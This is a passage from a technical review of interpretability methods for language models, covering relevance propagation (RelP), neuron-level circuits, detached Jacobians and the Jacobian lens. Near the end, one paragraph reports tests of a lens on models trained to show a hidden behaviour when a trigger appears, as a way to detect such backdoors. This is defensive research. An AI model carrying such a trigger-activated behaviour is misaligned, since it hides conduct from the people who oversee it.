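| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.76 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
| −3 | −0.14 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

At −3 the ordinary gradient gives the contribution the wrong sign. Freezing σ(x) replaces the slope at x with the average slope between zero and x, so for this step RelP gives the same result as integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, without the extra passes.

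Freezing the attention weights works as it does in an attribution graph, and the scores then add up because the head's output is linear.

The halving rule is for *gated* MLP layers, which Llama models use. Each neuron in such a layer takes two weighted sums of the stream, applies SiLU to one of them and multiplies the result by the other. Without halving, the contributions of the two factors add up to twice the output. For example, if u = 3 and v = 4, the output is u × v = 12. The derivative with respect to u is 4, so u's contribution is 3 × 4 = 12. The derivative with respect to v is 3, so v's contribution is also 12, and the total is 24. Halving the gradient reduces each contribution to 6, so the total is 12.

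Arora and colleagues prove the general case. With σ frozen, doubling the input to a gated layer quadruples its output. For any function that scales with the square of its input in this way, gradient times input adds up to exactly twice the output. Without the halving rule, each gated layer along a route would double the route's score, so a route through ten of them would score 1,024 times too high relative to one that bypasses them.

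These rules don't remove every error in a linear estimate. A ReLU already multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so freezing that factor changes nothing. In the toy network, RelP therefore overestimates the effect of a1 by the same amount as gradient times activation.

### Relevance against leave-one-out effects

Halving makes the contributions add up, but it also makes them less accurate as estimates of the effects of ablation. Setting u to zero lowers the product by 12, as the ordinary gradient predicted, while u's halved score is 6.

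You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show that splitting products equally has a further problem. The function x1·x2·x3 equals 24 at the values 2, 3 and 4. A program can multiply x1 and x2 first, or x2 and x3 first, with the same result:

| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal splitting, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
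| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Fall in output when the input alone is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The relevance scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the order doesn't change the function. This violates the axiom that equivalent networks should get equal attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues had used that axiom against earlier versions of LRP. The same problem occurred in small attention networks without a softmax, which You and colleagues trained on images of handwritten digits. They found that two ways of grouping the multiplications gave different scores, and that the scores did not consistently agree with the effects of removing inputs.

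They challenged AttnLRP, a 2024 method that splits relevance equally between attention weights and values and then passes it back through the softmax. They compared it with CP-LRP, which treats attention weights as constants. On BERT models that classify the sentiment of sentences and film reviews, CP-LRP's scores correlated better with the effects of removing one input at a time. Freezing attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers, while AttnLRP's rule was sometimes better in early ones.

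These results are mostly reassuring for RelP, which freezes attention as CP-LRP does. In a gated layer with σ frozen, only one product of two varying quantities remains, so there is nothing to regroup. But the general objection still holds, because RelP's scores depend on which quantities someone chooses to freeze. Arora and colleagues do not cite the critique, but they judge RelP by ablating whole circuits, which is a more relevant test for their purpose than checking whether it satisfies an axiom.

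Researchers also disagree somewhat about which test is right. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on tests that remove or insert many inputs in order of their scores. Removing one input at a time instead measures each input's individual effect, so it can miss inputs that substitute for each other.

### RelP on subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama 3.1 8B with the agreement task and the faithfulness measure of Marks and colleagues. For each of four sentence patterns, they chose the highest-scoring units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs.

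RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. It needed about 200 MLP neurons for almost perfect faithfulness, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two. Attention ran normally and is not included in the count, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when the training data contained only the original sentences, without their counterparts. It brought little improvement for sparse features trained on MLP outputs, and none for those trained on the residual stream.

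The advantage is much less clear on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. The table shows circuit-model distance on Llama 3.1 8B, for which lower is better:

| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP, integrated over inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
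| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP's mean on the benchmark only ties with that of plain EAP, though Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method. Two of its three first places are also ties. They report the best of several versions of RelP and give no results for the circuit performance ratio, the measure on which integrated gradients had helped most. So the case for RelP rests mainly on its results for neurons, where its rules for SiLU and gated products should matter most.

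### Direct or total influence

With the four rules alone, RelP computes total influence. If the backward pass also blocks the later MLP layers, it computes direct influence.

Direct influence works better for edges. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 top-scoring neurons and ranked the possible edges between them. They put the edges on a common scale by multiplying the source's share of the target's activation by the target's own score. In the toy network, a1 contributes 6 and a2 contributes −4 to m's activation of 2. Since m's score is 4, the edge from a1 gets 6/2 × 4 = 12 and the edge from a2 gets −4/2 × 4 = −8, which add up to m's score. With direct influence, about a tenth of the edges kept over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Total influence and integrated gradients both did worse, as expected if their edges count the same route more than once.

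The choice between direct and total scoring is less obvious for single neurons. Direct scoring undervalues a neuron that acts through later MLP layers. Total scoring can count the same effect twice, once for an early neuron and once for the later neuron it acts through. In the toy network, a1 scores 2 by direct influence and 14 by total influence.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, compared the two on Pythia-1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons. They had used direct scoring to study how the model handles agreement in phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Their final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting these to their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Doing the same to the head and all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions removed 83%.

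| Comparison of direct and total scoring | Result |
|---|---|
| Neurons shared by the two top 50s | 42 |
| Neurons shared by the two top 1,024s | 356 |
| Circuit neurons within the top 35 of both rankings | 18 of 18 |

The two methods therefore agree on the strongest neurons but not on the longer list. All 18 neurons rank highly by direct influence, which is expected because Yao and colleagues used that ranking to find many of them. All 18 also rank in the top 35 by total influence, which is better evidence. Integrated gradients also ranked them all in its top 35, and it shared 44 of its top 50 neurons with RelP.

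The choice of scoring also did not affect their main conclusion that the mechanism becomes concentrated in fewer neurons during training. Early in training, the top 16 neurons recovered only 11% to 18% of the effect of a much larger set. By the end, they recovered 52% to 66% with either kind of scoring.

Agreement may be an easy case, because much of the mechanism consists of neurons that strengthen a signal for plural subjects and one head that moves it to the verb. I expect the two rankings to differ more on tasks that require several MLP steps in a row.

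### Plain gradients on known arithmetic neurons

The ordinary gradient can also find important neurons without any of these rules. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) checked it against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already identified in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons perform addition in sums and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. Feucht and colleagues had used a different method, learning which directions in the model carry the result and selecting the neurons that write along those directions.

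Shilov and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the top prediction's log-probability, ignored the sign, and averaged over 256 prompts of each type. They then counted how many known neurons were among the 40 with the highest scores:

| Task | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 |
| Hours | 26 | 20 |
| Months | 16 | 13 |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 |

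The layer has 14,336 neurons, so a random choice of 40 would usually contain none of them. The result is strong evidence that plain gradients find relevant neurons, but they missed 11 of the 28 for addition. Some of those 11 may matter less than the original selection implied, since it was not based on ablating each neuron.

Shilov and colleagues then used the same score on ten million prompts to find groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together. In a smaller run, they compared scoring methods by the share of prompts on which the resulting groups passed ablation tests. Activation times gradient reached 9.9%, the gradient alone 6.3%, and activation alone 2.7%, which was no better than shuffled groups. They did not test RelP, so it is unclear whether its rules would have found more.

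One of their groups also shows why removing one unit at a time is an imperfect standard. The group's six neurons, in six layers, make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changes most predictions substantially. But when Shilov and colleagues kept only these six and a few constantly important neurons in those layers, removing any one of the six made almost no difference. A score that perfectly matched single ablations would therefore be near zero for all six.

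### Whether learned features are needed

If a few hundred neurons can account for a behaviour, it is less clear why researchers should train sparse features. Arora and colleagues argue for trying neurons first. Neurons need no error nodes or extra training, and researchers can follow them through a model's development, as Yao and colleagues did. Learned features can also split one concept into several parts, or fail to activate where they should.

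Arora and colleagues also object to how Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons. That comparison selected neurons by activation, not by gradients.

To show that neurons can also reveal intermediate steps, Arora and colleagues traced how a model answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 of the 257 high-scoring neurons that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that researchers at Anthropic had found with transcoders in a different model. Rescaling five of the six groups changed the answer in the expected way, but rescaling the "state" group did not change the top prediction. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

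The main argument for learned features is that people can interpret them. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and their Dallas example leaves out more than 200 of the neurons they found. Single neurons can also be confusing. One important neuron in the agreement circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

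The size comparison also has limits. Arora and colleagues mostly used a simple grammatical task, and they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than with the cross-layer transcoders used for attribution graphs. Gated neurons lack the linear pre-activation of transcoder features, so the effect of one input on a neuron depends on its other inputs.

The large search by Shilov and colleagues gives some support to each side. It found thousands of small groups of neurons for grammar, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. But groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on only 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The true percentages could be much higher, because the search considered only the last token position and put each neuron in a single group at each level of detail. Still, nobody has shown that small groups of neurons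 explain most of what a language model does.

Neurons now seem the better starting point for finding units that control a specific behaviour, since they need no extra training and do about as well as learned features in ablation tests. The case for learned features is stronger when the aim is to read a chain of intermediate steps. To settle that, researchers would need to compare transcoders and gradient-selected neurons on the same model and prompts, and have people judge how well they understand each graph.

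## Jacobians of the whole network, for one prompt and averaged over many

The methods described so far score chosen units, such as neurons or learned features. Researchers can also compute the full Jacobian between two points in a network and look for structure in the matrix. This requires no learned features, but it takes one backward pass for each entry of the target vector. For a single prompt, the matrix can reproduce the model's output almost exactly. Averaging the matrix over many prompts gives a fixed linear map from a middle layer to the model's vocabulary.

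### An exact linear map for one prompt

In the toy network, multiplying the Jacobian (7, −9) by the inputs (2, 1) gives exactly y. The ordinary Jacobian of a transformer doesn't have this property, because of the nonlinear steps that RelP's rules address.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, restored the property with stop-gradients. The backward pass freezes the normalisation divisors and attention weights, as in RelP. In each gated MLP neuron, it freezes the whole SiLU factor but not the factor that multiplies it. The result is the *detached Jacobian*, a set of matrices J⁺, one for each token of the prompt:

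```
y = J⁺_1·x_1 + J⁺_2·x_2 + … + J⁺_k·x_k
```

Here x_i is the embedding of token i, and y is the final vector from which the model computes its logits. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only its own token's embedding. The sum is exact only if the layers have no constant terms, as in many open models.

Golden tested this on six model families, with models of up to 70 billion weights. The error was about a millionth of the output's spread at 32-bit precision and a thousandth at 16-bit precision. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

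This accuracy confirms that the calculation is correct, but not that the right quantities were frozen. If a gated neuron multiplies a SiLU output of 3 by 4, Golden's rule credits all 12 to the second factor, while RelP credits 6 to each, and both splits total 12. Even the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx), which contains no information about the network, maps a vector x exactly to y. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it comes from the model's weights, but it is still one of many matrices that give the exact output. Golden also notes that it is accurate only at the original prompt and not for nearby inputs, so it divides the prediction among the inputs but doesn't show how changing them would affect it.

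Golden interpreted the matrices with the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". In each matrix, a few pairs were much stronger than the rest. The strongest output directions corresponded to tokens such as "most" and "one", and the strongest input directions to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt. In other models, some output directions corresponded to words about bridges and local geography, especially the Golden Gate Bridge.

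The method needs no training, but it has to compute new matrices for every prompt. The embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so one prompt takes 3,072 backward passes, and each token's matrix has 9.4 million entries.

### Averaging over a thousand prompts

An averaged Jacobian can be reused on new prompts. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues used averaged Jacobians to decode individual relations. Their map for "plays instrument", for example, turns the model's representation of Miles Davis into its representation of a trumpet.

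Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extended the idea from single relations to everything between a middle layer and the output. Their *Jacobian lens* for layer ℓ is the matrix

```
J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t
      over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t
```

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what an activation generally makes the model say with how this particular prompt uses it. The average is meant to keep only the general part.

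Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts similar to pretraining text. For each prompt, a program can add up one entry of the final stream over all positions and differentiate the sum, which covers every target position and every earlier layer in one backward pass. With 4,096 entries, the 1,000 prompts take about 4.1 million backward passes. The program stores only a running average for each layer.

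Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that the published code sums over later positions instead of averaging over them. If all prompts have the same length and every pair of positions counts equally, summing changes the matrix only by a constant factor, which normalisation later removes. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt because they attract unusual amounts of attention.

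Fitting the lens is practical even for fairly large models. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted lenses for 63 layers of a model with 27 billion weights in about three hours, using at most three B200 GPUs. Reading an activation afterwards takes one matrix multiplication and the model's usual output step.

### From an activation to a list of words

To read an activation, we multiply it by the lens matrix and then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U:

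```
lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ·h_ℓ))
```

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation tends to make the model output, either immediately or later in the text.

The older *logit lens* applies the unembedding directly to the middle layer's activation, which amounts to setting J_ℓ to the identity. It keeps only the route to the output that bypasses every later layer. Suppose the stream has two entries, and the unembedding uses the first as the score for "leg" and the second as the score for "spider". If the middle layer's activation is (3, 1), the logit lens ranks "leg" first. If the later layers, on average, double the first entry and then swap the two, the Jacobian lens gets (1, 6) and ranks "spider" first.

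The *tuned lens*, from 2023, also uses one linear map per layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate steps, because anything that correlates with the answer helps it match the prediction. They found the logit lens more useful for seeing those steps. The logit lens agreed closely with the Jacobian lens in the last several layers but was less reliable in earlier ones.

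The Jacobian lens's readouts were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they switched to showing the next token. The lens also has no single vector for a concept whose name takes several tokens, a limitation that Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) address in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*.

Between these layers, the lens can show intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 to the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". In the lens, 21 reaches the top rank first, 42 reaches it about eight layers later (with the network's depth scaled to 100), and 49 reaches it only in the final layers.

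Results on small models are mixed. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested, though on only one metric. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports better readouts than the logit lens on all six of its test suites for a model with 0.8 billion weights. Neither is strong evidence, but the Jacobian lens doesn't always do better than the logit lens.

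### Swapping lens directions

The lens is built from derivatives, so it should identify directions that affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with much larger changes than a derivative describes. Each token has a *lens vector*, its row of W_U·J_ℓ. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each lens vector the activation contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They did this at every token position in a range of layers.

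On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which isn't in the prompt. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this one, swapping the step for a random alternative made the matching answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

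A swap could succeed merely because the "ant" vector already contained some of the direction for "6". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers directly. The intermediate swaps took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8".

The same swap can also change the answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the correct new answer first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and they failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

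Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether lens directions matter more than other directions that represent the same concept. They built concept vectors from average activations, without using the lens. They split each vector into two parts, one made from a few lens vectors and the other containing the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

| Test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lens vectors | Lens part of concept vector | Remainder |
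|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item the model is thinking of (new item in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with an unstated step (new answer first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vectors' variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second. The first test's result is partly expected, because the split removes from the remainder the directions that make the model say the word. The second test is stronger evidence because the concept being swapped is not the word being scored. When the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so even the remainder's effect seems to pass mostly through those directions.

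However, a word that appears in the lens may not affect the task the model is doing. The model read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. For one Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and the author it gave as an example. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often in that task as in the others. The lens estimates an average effect, so a researcher still has to intervene to find the effect on a particular prompt.

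In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still write fluently and do much of its routine processing, but it performed poorly on more complex reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the results as evidence for something like a "global workspace". In one theory of consciousness, this is a small set of contents that many processes in the brain can use.

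These experiments are good evidence that lens vectors often point in causally important directions, but weaker evidence of how large the effects are, since the swaps were large and covered many layers and positions. A commenter on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that the lens identifies a network's variables but not how the network computes them. Golden has argued that an exact Jacobian for one input can capture that computation in certain nonlinear networks.

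### What an average loses

The basic problem with averaging is that the average Jacobian can be wrong in every case it covers. In the toy network, the Jacobian of y is (7, −9) when the neuron is on and (1, −1) when the neuron is off. If each case occurs half the time, the average is (4, −5). At the inputs (2, 1), this average gives 3 instead of 5.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared the singular values of Jacobians from individual prompts with those of the mean Jacobian in four open language models. The mean looked unlike the individual matrices, so we can't assume that the lens describes what a model does on a typical prompt.

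They then worked out which directions survive averaging. For a direction v of length 1, the size of the lens's response is the product of three quantities:

```
‖J·v‖ = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence
```

- *Magnitude* is the average size of the response to a small push along v, regardless of which way the response points.
- *Lag coherence* is the fraction of this size that remains after averaging over later token positions. It is high for something like the topic of a document and low for something that changes from word to word, such as the part of speech.
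- *Context coherence* is the fraction that then remains after averaging over contexts. It is low if the same direction has different effects in different prompts.

Suppose a push along v raises a logit by 7 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 5 in the other half, and the effect is the same at every later position. The magnitude is 6 and the lag coherence is 1, but the average effect is 1, so the context coherence is 1/6. The lens would rank v below a direction that raises the logit by 2 in every context, although v has three times as much influence on an average prompt.

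A weak lens response can therefore mean that a direction has little influence or that its influence depends on the context. The formula doesn't contain the variance of the activations, which fits the finding that lens vectors account for little of that variance. Each token's lens vector is a mixture of the directions that survive averaging, weighted by how well their effects match the token's row of the unembedding matrix.

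Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on sequences generated by a few hidden states that move around rings. When they changed how long the states persisted and how fast they moved, the lens changed as predicted, for both an ideal predictor and a small transformer. This supports the theory in a setting where the researchers could control its quantities, but it's weaker evidence about large language models. Ostrow and colleagues' formula also starts at the next token position, whereas Gurnee and colleagues include the current one, where the residual stream carries an activation directly to the output.

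### Selecting what to average

One response is to average over fewer pairs of positions. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the largest Jacobians were concentrated at short distances and at a few positions. They treated the rest as noise and improved the lens by keeping only the top 10% to 20% of pairs. This helps when the other Jacobians are small and noisy, but not when large Jacobians differ from one another.

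Ayonrinde and Lindsey average within groups of similar activations instead. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, their *J++ lens* sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes a mean Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the means:

```
J⁺⁺ = w_1·J_1 + w_2·J_2 + … + w_8·J_8
```

They choose the weights w_i so that the lens reveals known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions. A cluster with incoherent readouts gets a small or negative weight. They also compute the Jacobians with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps noise from building up through normalisation and gated MLP layers. *R-lens* describes another variant that changes the backward pass, and reports clearer readouts in early layers and more causally important directions than the original lens gives.

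Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++ lens on models they had trained to show a hidden behaviour when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They took the main directions in which training had changed the weights, decoded them into words, and checked how highly a word for the behaviour ranked. For a model trained to talk about whales, the best whale word ranked 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and 1st with the J++ lens. The J++ lens beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the Jacobian lens in 11. The Jacobian lens often ranked the word higher within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, which worsened the word's ranking when the layers were combined.

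This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that clustering caused the improvement, because the J++ lens also has different backward rules and weights fitted to labelled questions. When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded differences in activations instead of weights, the results were mixed. The final lens is still one matrix per layer, so although it can leave out unhelpful contexts, it can't give the same activation different meanings in different contexts.

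### Looped transformers

Looped transformers run the same layers several times, so researchers can use them to test how far an averaged Jacobian can carry information. Wang and Reid compared two looped transformers, Ouro and Huginn, with Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer. Ouro runs a stack of 48 layers four times and is trained to make a usable prediction at the end of each loop. Huginn runs a core of four layers a variable number of times, 16 in these tests, and feeds the encoded input back in each time.

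In all three models, the average Jacobian shrank with distance from the target layer, as the direction of the response varied more between prompts. On a scale where the identity matrix has size 1, its size in Ouro was 1.24 one layer before the target and 0.13 to 0.3 more than a loop away. In Qwen, its size was 0.46 over 39 layers, and the lens's top token matched the model's final prediction only 2% of the time.

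Yet the lens could still carry a specific concept over this distance. Wang and Reid used a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", which never mentions Italy:

| Route | Layers crossed | Similarity to the real target state | "Italy" still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layer to output | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle layer to end of the same loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
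| Ouro, second loop to third loop | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The similarity is the cosine between the vector that the lens produces and the model's actual state. The lens can be useful even when this value is low, because a few directions that are consistent across prompts can remain when most cancel, and a higher value doesn't guarantee that the lens is reliable. At the end of each loop, Ouro turns its state into a prediction, and the next loop has to rebuild concepts such as "Italy" from it. A single lens aimed at the final output showed mostly punctuation in the first three loops, but fitting a separate lens to the end of each loop recovered the missing concepts.

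Huginn had no such break, but each lens worked only over about two repetitions of the core. Lenses fitted separately to the 8th and 12th repetitions were almost identical at matching distances (cosine similarity 0.9991), so a lens from one repetition can be reused for another.

Joining short lenses to cover a longer distance can also fail. The chain rule holds for the Jacobians of a single prompt, but not for averages. If both stages have a slope of 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, the average product is 5, but the product of the averages is 4. Wang and Reid compared the product of the short lenses with the long lens in each model, and found cosine similarities of 0.94 to 1.00 for Ouro, 0.69 to 0.95 for Qwen and 0.25 to 0.84 for Huginn. Short lenses can therefore replace a long one in Ouro, but not in Huginn.

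The same limits affected interventions. In Ouro, a change had to cover every remaining loop, because later loops tended to rebuild the original concept. In Huginn, changes worked only within the last two or so repetitions. In 98% of trials, they redirected concepts that the model had computed itself, but the model never named a concept injected from outside (0 of 97).

### Mamba models

Mamba models replace attention with a *recurrent state*, a summary of the text so far that each layer updates at every token, so a lens on the residual stream can miss information stored in this state. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) fits a second lens to the state by averaging the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the state.

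They scored each lens by how highly it ranked known intermediate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the six types of task for Mamba-2:

| Task | Residual lens | State lens |
|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 |
| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 |
| Questions with several steps | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 |

The state lens also beat the residual lens on the other two types, though it scored only 0.101 on poetry. The two readouts added together beat the residual lens on at least five of the six types in all four Mamba models. On questions with several steps, an equally weighted combination scored 0.679. Shuffling the state's entries reduced this to 0.431, so the improvement didn't come merely from having more numbers to read.

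Reading a concept proved easier than changing the model's reasoning with it. The swap that Gurnee and colleagues used had limited and variable effects. Wang and Reid therefore tried a different edit, which moves an activation x from a source direction a towards a target direction b:

```
x_new = x + |x·a| × (b − a)
```

Without the absolute value, a negative x·a would push the activation away from the target. The new edit worked better than the original swap in all five models where both were tested on naming a concept. But on questions with an intermediate step, it often made the model say the new concept instead of using it. For example, if the edit changed the intermediate country from Brazil to Mexico and the question asked for the country's language, the right answer would be "Spanish", but the model might say "Mexico".
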